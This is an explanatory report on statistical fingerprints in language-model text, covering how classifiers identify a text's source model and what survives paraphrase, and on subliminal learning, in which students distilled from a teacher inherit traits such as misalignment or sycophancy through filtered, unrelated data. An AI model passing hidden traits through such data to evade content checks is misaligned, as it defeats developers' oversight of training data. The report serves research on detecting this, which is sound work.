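# Statistical fingerprints in language-model text, and whether they carry traits to models of other architectures

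## What is a model's fingerprint, and why might it matter for behaviour?

Large language models leave statistical regularities in the text they produce. For example, one model may use certain words slightly more often than another, or open its answers in a recurring way. When a classifier (a program trained to sort items into categories) can use these regularities to tell one model's text from another's, they make up that model's fingerprint. Developers routinely train new models on text from older ones, so fingerprints end up in training data. A model trained this way sometimes also acquires one of the older model's behavioural tendencies, or traits, even when the text has nothing to do with that trait. This report covers how far fingerprints and the transfer of traits are connected, and whether traits can pass this way between models of different designs.

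### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Two runs on the same prompt will usually differ, but the probabilities behind them stay fixed. The model's fingerprint seems to lie in these probabilities too. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues could barely distinguish texts that one model had produced under different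 sampling methods, but could easily separate texts from different models.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are its weights. Its architecture is the number of layers in that chain, their width, and the type of computation each one performs. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer combines information from the preceding tokens. The last layer, the unembedding matrix, turns the network's internal state into a score for each token, and a standard function (softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. Two transformers can still have different architectures. If one has 12 layers and the other has 24, their weights don't correspond one to one, so the two networks cannot start from the same weights.

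Training begins from random weights, called the network's initialization. Even before training, a network favours some tokens over others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained network with 1.2 billion weights and recorded which token it ranked highest each time. The vocabulary had roughly 50,000 tokens. The token most often ranked first was number 23,062 with one random seed and number 20,694 with another, and the latter came first for about a tenth of the longest sequences. They found that these biases persist through training, strongly enough to distinguish models that differ only in their seed.

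Nearly all of a model's competence comes from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to raise the probability of the actual next token across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by shorter stages of 50 to 100 billion tokens each (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This produces a base model, which developers then fine-tune by continuing to train it on much smaller and more specialised data. From the Olmo 3 base, the developers made one variant that writes out its reasoning before answering, another that answers directly, and a third for research on reinforcement learning. Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

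### Teachers, students and two kinds of label

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out its two basic forms. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on tokens sampled from the teacher. If the teacher wrote "all" after "So long and thanks for", the training loss at that position is −log p("all"), where p is the student's probability, and training pushes that probability up. In soft-label distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, such as 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the", and the loss measures the gap between those probabilities and its own. A common choice of loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of q × log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability.

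Soft labels contain more information per position, but more hard-label samples can make up part of the difference. Over many samples in the same context, "all" would appear about 44% of the time, and the average hard-label loss would differ from this soft-label loss only by a constant that the student cannot affect. As Wang and colleagues point out, this equivalence holds for the ideal average, but with finite data and a student of limited capacity, the two methods can produce different students. The equivalence means that if a hidden trait changes the teacher's probabilities in contexts that the training text covers, enough of that text will contain evidence of the change, whether or not readers can see it. It remains to be shown that training will turn this evidence into behaviour.

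To use soft labels, a developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that the two models at least partly share. Hard labels require only text, as Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, so anyone who can query a commercial model can use them. Their survey mainly covers a variant in which the student generates the text and the teacher supplies guidance, such as its probabilities, at each position, so the teacher can influence the student without writing any of the training text.

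Developers commonly distil models across architectures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists six students that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. A developer can check such samples for errors and unwanted subjects. If a statistical trace could carry a trait into the students, that check would not be enough, because the samples would contain no objectionable sentence to remove.

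### Degrees of kinship

How closely a teacher and a student are related turns out to matter a great deal, and "different model" covers several situations. Three degrees of kinship will recur:

- **Same base model.** Teacher and student begin fine-tuning from identical weights. The variants of Olmo 3 are related in this way, and so are most teacher–student pairs in the early experiments on hidden traits.
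- **Same architecture, different initialization.** The two networks have the same layout, but each grew from its own random weights. Such pairs are rare outside research, since few developers pretrain the same network twice. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo retrained small networks of the Pythia family to obtain them.
- **Different architecture.** The networks differ in layers, width or type of computation. Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B are an example from the same work. So are Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, despite the common name, because they differ in depth and width.

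Some pairs of models are only partly related. Tang and colleagues also used networks that started from the same random weights but went through their pretraining data in a different order, so they share an initialization but not a base model. Models from unrelated laboratories may also have learned from much the same web pages, or may split text into tokens in similar ways, and either similarity could help a signal pass between them. An experiment that changes the architecture but keeps the same pretraining data therefore still leaves the teacher and student related.

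### What a text can contain besides its message

The content of a passage from a language model is what it communicates to a reader, such as a recipe, a proof, or an opinion about owls. Developers filter training data mostly by content, deleting passages that mention a forbidden subject or express a forbidden attitude.

A model also has a recognisable style. In the versions that Sun and colleagues studied, ChatGPT tended to open with "certainly" and put its key points in bold, while Claude favoured "according to the text" and plainer lists. An attentive reader can learn these habits and use them to guess the source of a short answer, and an editor can remove them.

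Some patterns in a model's text are subtler than style and have no meaning to a reader. Sun and colleagues counted common words and found that Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models, a difference nobody notices in a single answer. Such patterns also appear when a model is asked to continue a list of numbers. The list has no subject and hardly any style, but some numbers come up more often than others, and these frequencies can shift when the model's other behaviour changes. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in such lists with random draws that kept only the teacher model's overall frequencies. Student models trained on these lists still partly acquired the teacher's preference for a particular animal.

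The boundary between style and content is not sharp. One reader might call a preference for gloomy adjectives style, while another might call it content. A filter for the word "owl" will also miss a passage about night-time hunting on silent wings. This is a constant difficulty in the experiments, because when a trait passes through ordinary prose, it is hard to rule out that the prose contained hints of it.

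### Fingerprint and trait

A model's fingerprint, as the term is used here, consists of intrinsic and unintended regularities in its text, such as ChatGPT's "certainly", that identify the source without any change to the model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition for generated content and contrasts fingerprints with watermarks, which are signals that someone embeds on purpose and later checks with a key. A secret rule that favours half the vocabulary is one example of a watermark. Elsewhere in the literature, "fingerprint" can also refer to features of a model's weights or its replies to specially designed prompts.

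To detect a fingerprint, researchers give several models the same prompts, train a classifier on some of the answers to identify which model wrote each one, and test it on the rest. If the models' answers came from the same distribution, the classifier could do no better than chance, so its accuracy measures how far the distributions differ. The result always depends on which models are compared, and a pattern that separates Claude from Gemini may be useless for separating two versions of Claude. Very slight differences in how models are trained can produce a fingerprint. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models with the same architecture on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. A classifier still beat chance at telling their text apart, although the difference faded with longer training.

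A trait, by contrast, is a tendency in what a model does, which researchers measure with questions unrelated to the training text. The standard example is a favourite animal. In their hard-label experiments, Tang and colleagues fine-tune a teacher model to name a particular animal, such as a dog, when asked for a preference. They have the teacher write number sequences, filter them, and train a student model on the rest. They then measure the probability that the student gives to "dog" after a prompt about preferences. They also test prompts that don't call for an animal, such as sums, to check that the word has not become more likely everywhere.

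That probability means little by itself, because training on thousands of number lists might change it for reasons unrelated to dogs. The experiment therefore needs a matched control, a second student trained in the same way on numbers from the same model without the preference. Only the difference between the two students counts as transfer. When a student acquires a trait from data that neither mentions nor suggests it, this is usually called subliminal learning. Favourite animals are convenient to test because they are harmless and easy to score, but the traits of interest are ones such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or misalignment (pursuing aims that the developer did not intend).

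A fingerprint reflects the difference between two models' probability distributions over text, called the identity signal. A trait leaves a mark in the text only if the same model writes differently with the trait than without it, and this difference is the trait signal. Both signals are statistical and a reader can miss either one, but their definitions don't require them to be the same.

### The puzzle

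Fingerprints are easy to detect. A classifier built by Sun and colleagues identified which of five chat models had written a text 97% of the time. Student models inherit fingerprints from the teacher models whose text they are trained on, and can take on a teacher's recognisable manner even when it comes from a different family. Hidden traits are also regularities in the teacher's text, but in the first experiments on subliminal learning, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, they generally passed only when teacher and student had the same base model. Similarity between models even seems to have opposite effects on identification and trait transfer. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that identification gets harder as the candidate models become more alike, whereas number lists carry traits best between the most similar models. Later work, including that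 of Tang and colleagues, has reported transfer between less closely related models, so the original restriction no longer looks absolute.

There are three possible answers to whether fingerprints carry traits.

One view is that fingerprints only identify the model that wrote the text. If so, a student that copies its teacher's word frequencies has learned only a way of writing, and any trait it picks up must come from something else, such as a hint in the content that a filter missed. The number-list experiments make it hard to maintain that content is always responsible. They are still consistent with the narrower view that the patterns identifying the teacher may be separate from those transmitting its trait. In that case, the strength of a fingerprint would not indicate how likely the trait is to pass to the student.

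Fingerprints may carry traits only between closely related models, because the effect of a training step depends on the weights it starts from. A shift in number frequencies that makes one network favour dogs might have no consistent effect on an unrelated one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues for a moderate form of this hypothesis, in which transfer relies on model-specific components and therefore weakens between models without vanishing. A strict form predicts that students initialized differently from their teacher will be indistinguishable from their matched controls.

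*Fingerprints carry traits to any student.* Networks trained on similar human text may come to link words and numbers in similar ways. A trait would then change the teacher's probabilities in a pattern that other networks can pick up. This hypothesis predicts that students will differ from the controls however distantly related they are to the teacher, though perhaps only slightly when the architectures differ.

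These answers are hard to tell apart because positive and negative results have different weaknesses. Tang and colleagues asked whether transfer occurs for at least some combinations of teacher, student and training settings. A positive result shows that transfer doesn't require a shared initialization, but not that every student is susceptible. A failure to transfer means little if the student could not have acquired the trait by any route. *Beyond Owls* (2026), which uses skill at counting letters in place of a favourite animal, includes a check for this. A Nemotron student's response to text from a Qwen teacher can count for or against transfer only if Nemotron can learn the task, and direct training on letter counting did raise its accuracy to 80.9%.

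## How accurately can the source of a text be identified?

A classifier trained on thousands of examples from each candidate model can identify the source of a text almost perfectly. Accuracy falls when the candidates are closely related, when a developer has released a new version of a model since the classifier was trained, or when the text comes from a less familiar laboratory.

### Classifiers for the models of 2024

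Sun and colleagues tested five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They used each open model in two forms, the base model and the "instruct" version that its developer had tuned to follow instructions. The chat and instruct models answered prompts from a collection of dialogues, and the base models continued passages of web text. The researchers gave every model in a group the same prompts and collected 11,000 texts from each, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

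They built their classifier on LLM2vec, a language model adapted to summarise a whole text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They added a layer that converts the embedding into one score per candidate model, then fine-tuned the classifier to give the true source the highest score. It was 97.1% accurate on the five chat models, where guessing would give 20%. On the four open models, where guessing would give 25%, it was 96.3% accurate for the instruct versions and 87.3% for the base versions. The later stages of training therefore seem to strengthen the fingerprint, although the different prompts may explain part of the gap.

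These accuracies put a lower limit on how far apart two models' distributions are. If two sources are equally likely, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between their distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. If a classifier has accuracy a, then d is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. The classifier separated ChatGPT and Claude 99.3% of the time, so their distance is at least 0.986. Low accuracy is weaker evidence about the distance, because a better classifier might find differences that the first one missed. When Sun and colleagues replaced LLM2vec with BERT, an older network, accuracy on the same texts from the base models dropped from 87.3% to 66.0%.

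Related models are harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion weights, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It could hardly distinguish the 14- and 32-billion versions (63.1%, where guessing gives 50%), but did much better with the 14- and 72-billion ones (85.5%). Using a simpler classifier and only 799 prompts, Modarres and colleagues separated pairs of newer Llama models 61% to 72% of the time. They could also detect differences between a model and a copy they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems with LoRA. The teachers in the trait experiments are usually lightly fine-tuned copies of this kind, so the 97% accuracy for unrelated chat models is a poor guide to how visible a trait will be in the teachers' text.

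Sun and colleagues also checked whether the classifier had learned something peculiar to one set of prompts, by training it on answers to one of four prompt collections and testing it on the other three. Accuracy for the four instruct models stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%. For example, a classifier trained on largely synthetic dialogues scored 92.4% on answers to real users' questions. Length and layout also made little difference. A classifier reached 93.0% when trained on answers to prompts that asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when the prompts asked for plain text without lists or bold type. With chat and instruct models, the first token of an answer alone gave about 50% accuracy, and accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens.

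### New versions and new subjects

In all these tests, the classifier was trained on the same models it later had to recognise. Developers replace their models every few months, so a classifier in real use soon has to identify text from versions it wasn't trained on. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark, MAABench, to measure how much this matters. It covers four versions of each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Classifiers train only on the oldest version in each family, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, with about 30,000 texts per family. They then assign texts from later versions, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 5, to a family. Every text is 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, so headings and bullet points can't reveal the source.

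The training texts are news stories, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. To test new domains, the researchers had the models write patent abstracts and forum questions. They also told each model to write as a persona, such as a patent specialist, so this test changes the instructions as well as the subject.

Ko and colleagues trained a classifier of Sun and colleagues' type on this data and compared it with their own method, ATLAS. For each family, ATLAS estimates how probable a text would be if that family had written it. It adds a separate learned prefix and small LoRA update for each family to the same frozen language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trains these additions to raise the probability of that family's texts. The training does not penalise wrong guesses about the source. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, as in hard-label distillation, so each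 set of additions turns the frozen model into a modest student of one family.

To identify a new text, a program runs it through the model once with each family's additions, which gives five probabilities for every token. The program could add up the logarithms and pick the family with the highest total, but a few surprising tokens might then outweigh all the others. ATLAS limits their influence by giving family k the following score at each token:

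r_k = the product, over every other family j, of min(p_k / p_j, 1)

Here p_k is the probability of the token with family k's additions in place. The score is 1 if no other family gives the token a higher probability, and falls towards 0 the further another family's probability exceeds p_k. ATLAS averages these scores and several softened versions of them over the text, then chooses the family with the highest average.

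Suppose there are only two families, A and B, and one token is 1,000 times more probable under A. On the logarithmic scale, that token counts about as much as ten tokens that are each twice as probable under B. With the ATLAS score, B loses just under one point on that token, and A would lose about the same on only two of the tokens that favor B.

The two methods did equally well on familiar material and diverged on new versions:

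| Test texts | Embedding classifier | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and domains as in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New domains | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| New versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New versions and new domains | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Ko and colleagues argue that a classifier can succeed in training by using any cues that separate the sources, including some that disappear in the next version. A model of the whole text has to account for every token, so it may retain many weaker regularities that last longer. Their tests of the separate components fit this explanation, since most of ATLAS's advantage came from modelling the text itself. With 10,000 training texts per family, the embedding classifier scored 66.0% on new versions. A stripped-down ATLAS, which shared most of its additions across families and used a plain average of log-probabilities, scored 76.1%. Giving each family its own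 update raised this to 78.2%, and the capped score raised it to 82.8%.

A model family's fingerprint changes across versions. ATLAS was less accurate on versions further from the one used in its training, and its errors mostly went in one direction. It attributed 32.5% of texts from newer Gemini models to Claude, and 52.5% when the domain was also new, but still correctly attributed more than 92% of Claude's own texts. Sources are also harder to identify when models revise or continue a human's writing. On a separate benchmark of seven small open models, ATLAS's accuracy fell from 99.8% on ordinary news articles to 41.9% on these mixed texts.

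### Naming the source without training

The most capable current language models can often recognise a text's source without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave five such models one text at a time and asked which developer, model family and version had produced it. The models had no examples, list of candidates or web search. The texts came from 34 models that 11 laboratories released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each of the 34 wrote up to 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces, for a total of about 2,500 texts.

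The table shows how often each model named the right laboratory, and how often it named the exact version:

| Model doing the identifying | Right laboratory: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right laboratory: texts from the other eight | Exact version: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
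| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Some models may have scored well on texts from the three large laboratories partly because they named those laboratories so often. GPT-6.1 Sol answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the texts, so it was bound to get most of OpenAI's right. This habit can't explain the results of the top three models, because a model that always gave the same answer would be right for at most 38% of the texts from these laboratories, and Claude Fable 5.2 made only two mistakes in 973. The top three were also no better at recognising text from their own laboratory than from the other two, so they weren't just recognising their own output.

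When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", only 39%, because it also gave those answers for many texts from smaller laboratories. When it named one of the other eight, it was right 79% of the time. An answer of "Anthropic" is therefore weak evidence of a text's origin unless one can rule out the smaller laboratories.

A model seems able to identify the exact version that wrote a text only if that version has been public for some time. Fable 5.2 named the right version for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. It usually attributed those to an older model from the same laboratory. A laboratory's general style lasts longer across versions, so the laboratory can be identified even when the version is new. Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 94.7% of texts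 by GPT-6.1 Sol and 98.7% of texts by Gemini 4 Argon, though both models were released after it. Its accuracy also held up in seven other languages, where it named the right laboratory for 98.2% of opinion pieces from the three large laboratories and 15.8% of the rest.

These results look better than those of ATLAS on new versions, but the tests differ. Desai and colleagues' texts were much longer, with a median of about 900 to 2,000 words depending on the genre, and the models that wrote them used default settings without MAABench's ban on formatting. The models identifying the source had probably also been trained on text from several earlier versions, while ATLAS was trained on text from only one version per family.

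The failures on smaller laboratories have at least two causes. The identifying models seem to have defaulted to a familiar name for most of the open models whose texts they attributed to Claude, since their explanations mentioned few of Claude's typical traits. The cause is different for Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to Moonshot, but it attributed none of K3's to Moonshot and nearly all of them to Claude.

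To check whether K3 writes like Claude, Desai and colleagues used Burrows' Delta, a standard measure of stylistic distance. Their version compares the frequencies of the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. It also placed K3 closest to a Claude model. Among all the models outside the three large families, the closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT by this measure, the more often the identifying models mistook it for Claude (rank correlation 0.85). One possible cause of such resemblance is distillation from Claude, in which case the misidentification would be a clue to the model's training.

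### Do models write too much alike?

Several recent studies suggest that fingerprints should be fading. Desai and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2026), who found that different language models write very similarly, and others who report that the models' stories converge and that models from different laboratories share a dense style. It is still possible to identify which model wrote a text, which may seem odd given these similarities.

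Both findings can be true, because many small differences add up. Suppose that a certain word makes up 5% of one model's text and 4% of another's. In a 200-word text, it would appear about ten times for the first model and eight for the second, a difference smaller than the chance variation. Someone who counts only this word will identify the source correctly about 63% of the time. With 25 independent differences, each as informative as this one, accuracy rises to about 95%, although the two models' texts would still look much the same to a reader.

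Different chat models' answers to the same prompt share many words, but two answers from the same model share more. Sun and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. Answers from different models averaged 0.50, and answers from the same model averaged 0.66.

Modarres and colleagues provide a more direct test, because about half of their prompts came from Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues' collection of open-ended questions. Over all their prompts, a simple classifier identified which of eight model families had written an answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. To remove what the models had in common, they also averaged the embeddings of all eight answers to each prompt and subtracted this average from each one. Accuracy based on embeddings alone rose from 66.0% to 83.8%, because the shared content had been obscuring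 the differences between the models. This procedure needs every candidate's answer to the same prompt, so it is a diagnostic tool and would be of little use for a text of unknown origin.

Desai and colleagues measured the dense style with six features, such as stacks of three or more nouns, and statistically removed from their stylistic comparison whatever these features could predict. On average, the six features accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in the other stylistic features. After the correction, Kimi K3 was still closest to a Claude model, and the newest models from two other Chinese laboratories, Alibaba and MiniMax, were still closest to GPT models. A shared dense style therefore can't explain most of the differences between the families.

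Models' texts are harder to tell apart when the task leaves the models few choices. Modarres and colleagues found that their classifiers transferred well between sets of open-ended prompts, but that accuracy dropped sharply on highly constrained writing tasks. The number lists in the trait experiments are more constrained than essays or news stories, so a classifier that is accurate on prose may not be able to identify the source of such a list.

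## What is the fingerprint made of, and what survives a paraphrase?

Most of a model's fingerprint lies in its choice of words, though layout, word order and the content of its answers also contribute. A classifier trained on paraphrased texts can still identify their source, but one trained only on original texts often fails on paraphrases. The differences between models seem to come mainly from their training data and from post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a base model into an assistant. A model's random initial weights leave only a faint trace in its text.

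### Taking the text apart

Sun and colleagues removed some of the information from the models' answers and trained a new classifier on what was left, to find out where the differences lie. The table gives its accuracy for the same chat, instruct and base models as before. Guessing would give 20% for the chat models and 25% for the other two groups.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat | Instruct | Base |
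|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Special characters removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Special characters removed, words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Special characters removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |

The special characters are punctuation, formatting marks and extra white space. Without them, an answer is a plain string of words, so the classifier can't use bullet points, bold type or frequent semicolons. Removing them lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two points with the chat models but by twelve with the base models, whose words alone are less distinctive.

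Shuffling the words destroys grammar and the order of ideas, leaving only which words the answer contains and how often. This was enough for 88.9% accuracy. The result reflects more than style, because a shuffled answer keeps part of its content. For example, one user in the collection asked what cheese could replace Brie, and a shuffled answer still shows whether the model suggested Havarti or feta.

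Shuffling the letters leaves little except how often each letter occurs, and these frequencies are almost identical across models. Accuracy for the chat models fell to 39.1%, which is still nearly twice the accuracy of guessing, possibly because shuffling doesn't change the length of an answer.

A much simpler classifier confirmed the importance of words. Sun and colleagues counted the single words and pairs of adjacent words in each answer, and gave each one a weight called TF-IDF. In its basic form, this is

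weight = (frequency of the term in the answer) × log(number of answers / number of answers containing the term)

so a term that appears in nearly every answer counts for little. The classifier (a logistic regression) multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient for each candidate model, adds up the results, and picks the model with the highest total. It knows nothing about grammar or meaning, but it was right 85.5% of the time for the chat models and 83.7% for the instruct models.

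Because this classifier simply adds up a weight for each term, its largest coefficients show which phrases are typical of each model. For ChatGPT these included "such as" and "overall", and for Claude "based on" and "here". Llama's instruct version often introduced examples with "including", while Gemma's used "let me" and "know if", as in "let me know if you have questions". Most of these phrases are transitions or polite formulas that could appear in an answer on any subject. The base models' most typical terms were mainly ordinary words such as "the", "to" and "you".

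In the last test, Sun and colleagues replaced all the text with the marker "xxx" and kept only the formatting, such as headings, bold type and numbered lists. The classifier still identified which chat model had written the text 73.1% of the time. It did much worse with base models, which mostly write plain text.

These figures can't be added up into shares of the fingerprint, because the kinds of evidence overlap. A classifier reaches 73.1% accuracy from formatting alone, yet removing formatting and all punctuation from the full text lowers accuracy by only two points. When one kind of evidence is removed, a classifier can usually use another, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't mean the removed evidence was weak.

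Modarres and colleagues found a similar pattern with their eight model families. Their classifier combined measures of layout, grammar, words and meaning, and was right on 81.4% of the original answers. Cutting the beginning and end of each answer (usually 15 words from each) reduced accuracy to 76.1%, perhaps because this removed stock openings and closings. Removing the formatting reduced it to 71.9%, and removing capitals and punctuation reduced it to 67.0%. Over the three steps, accuracy using only measures of layout and punctuation fell from 52.4% to 25.6%, while accuracy using only counts of words and letter sequences fell less, from 80.1% to 67.8%.

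Grammar is part of the fingerprint too. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) compared how often models use each part of speech and found that the patterns differ between families and are especially uniform across sizes of Llama models. Modarres and colleagues could identify the family 60.7% of the time using only statistics of grammar and vocabulary.

### Paraphrases, translations and summaries

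A paraphrase changes many of the words at once. Sun and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers in three ways, then trained new classifiers on the results:

| Text given to the classifier | Chat | Instruct | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

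GPT-4o mini was not told which model had written each answer. Rewriting that depends only on the text can't add information about which model wrote it (the data-processing inequality), so the new classifiers must have relied on information that was already in the original answers in some form.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the words matters more to the fingerprint than the exact wording. That is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because a paraphrase can preserve much of the original style. GPT-4o mini could keep some of the original wording when it paraphrased. Even after translation into Chinese, a habit such as opening with "certainly" would survive if the translator usually rendered it with the same expression.

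Layout can also survive a paraphrase. Modarres and colleagues told their paraphrasing model, also GPT-4o mini, to keep the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists and to stay within about 15% of the original length. Accuracy from layout and punctuation alone fell only from 52.4% to 48.1%, while accuracy from all the measures combined fell from 81.4% to 71.9%. When they also trimmed the ends of the paraphrases and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, the combined accuracy was 55.9%, more than four times the rate for guessing, so a substantial signal remains even when both the wording and the visible layout have changed.

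Part of the fingerprint that survives a paraphrase is probably the content each model tends to include. A one-paragraph summary drops most details and gives every answer the same layout, but it still depends on which points the original made. Sun and colleagues looked for such differences by showing a language model pairs of unlabelled answers to the same prompts and asking it to describe each source. After 35 pairs, it described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and rich in background, and Claude's as brief and focused on essentials. Three other models gave much the same description. A tendency to give background or to be brief does not depend on particular words, so it could easily survive a paraphrase.

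Some of the fingerprint also persists across languages. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on English answers and tested them on the same models' Chinese answers. Classifiers using embeddings, which reflect meaning as well as style, were 40.2% accurate. Those using measures of grammar and vocabulary were only 16.8% accurate, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

A rewritten text might also contain the fingerprint of the model that rewrote it. This second fingerprint seems fairly weak, since rewriting is one of the constrained tasks on which models are hard to tell apart. A classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained on other prompts identified the rewriting model 35.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% when the models gave arguments or advice. The weakness of the second fingerprint may be one reason the original source remains so detectable.

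### Classifiers that have never seen a paraphrase

In Sun and colleagues' rewriting tests, the classifier learned from rewritten text. The results therefore show that information about the source survives, and leave open whether a classifier trained on the originals would still work. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested this with descriptions of financial risks written by seven models, where guessing would give about 14%. A classifier based on counts of words and word pairs identified the source of the originals 98.7% of the time. Without any further training, it then had to identify rewritten versions:

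| Rewriting method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Translation into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase by a model from a different family | 53.1% |
| Rewriting meant to make the source harder to detect | 46.9% |
| Rewriting in the style of companies' own risk reports | 29.0% |

The last method had an even stronger effect on a neural classifier. The accuracy of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, fell from 96.0% to 9.4%. That is below chance, so the new style seems to have consistently pushed texts towards the wrong candidates.

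However, the rewriting had not erased the evidence. When Armstrong included examples of all four methods in the training data, a classifier based on letter sequences was at least 99.3% accurate on each. When the training data covered only three methods, accuracy on the fourth averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4% for the imitation of company reports. The comparison with the earlier classifier is not exact, because that one used words. Still, most of its failures seem to come from having learned the wrong cues for rewritten text. All four methods came from one experimental set-up, so an unfamiliar kind of rewriting could be harder to classify.

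Armstrong tested whether a classifier can decline to answer when it can't identify the source reliably. The test used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible sources instead of a single answer. On text like the training data, the set should contain the true source 95% of the time. A set with exactly one member counts as naming a source, and any other set counts as declining to answer. The method named a single wrong source for only 0.3% of paraphrases, but for 40.8% of the imitations of company reports and 85.7% of those from the worst-affected model.

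Rewriting did much less to hide that a machine had produced the text. A separate classifier still distinguished the rewritten texts from human-written paragraphs almost perfectly. But the human paragraphs were extracts from company filings and the models' texts were summaries, so the classifier's accuracy may come partly from the difference in task.

Tests with retrained classifiers are more relevant to trait transfer than tests with fixed ones. A student model, like a new classifier, learns from whatever text it receives, so a paraphrase that defeats an existing detector may still leave regularities for the student to learn. Those regularities may or may not be related to a trait.

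### Where the differences come from

The sampling method contributes very little to the fingerprint. With a Llama model, Sun and colleagues could tell pairs of sampling methods apart only 50% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When they varied the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, their classifier picked the right one of five temperatures 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

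Post-training, by contrast, changes the model's underlying probabilities. Sun and colleagues could distinguish the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruct version made from it 96.8% of the time. Different prompts may again explain part of this accuracy. But the stock polite phrases and elaborate formatting that identify instruct models are largely absent from base models, which suggests that post-training adds them.

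Base models have fingerprints of their own, and Suzuki and colleagues tried to find the cause by removing differences between the models one after another. They began with six public base models of about 7 billion weights, each from a different developer. They then trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, to rule out training data as the cause of any differences. For each comparison, they trained a neural classifier and a simpler one that used only token counts.

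| What differed between the models | Guessing | Neural classifier | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, data and everything else | 16.7% | 85.0% | 49.2% |
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion weights) | 33.3% | 55.6% | 39.0% |
| Learning rate (size of the training steps) | 33.3% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| Initial weights and order of the data | 33.3% | 46.1% | 44.5% |
| Weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) | 33.3% | 43.0% | 37.9% |
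| Initial weights only | 33.3% | 39.9% | 38.0% |

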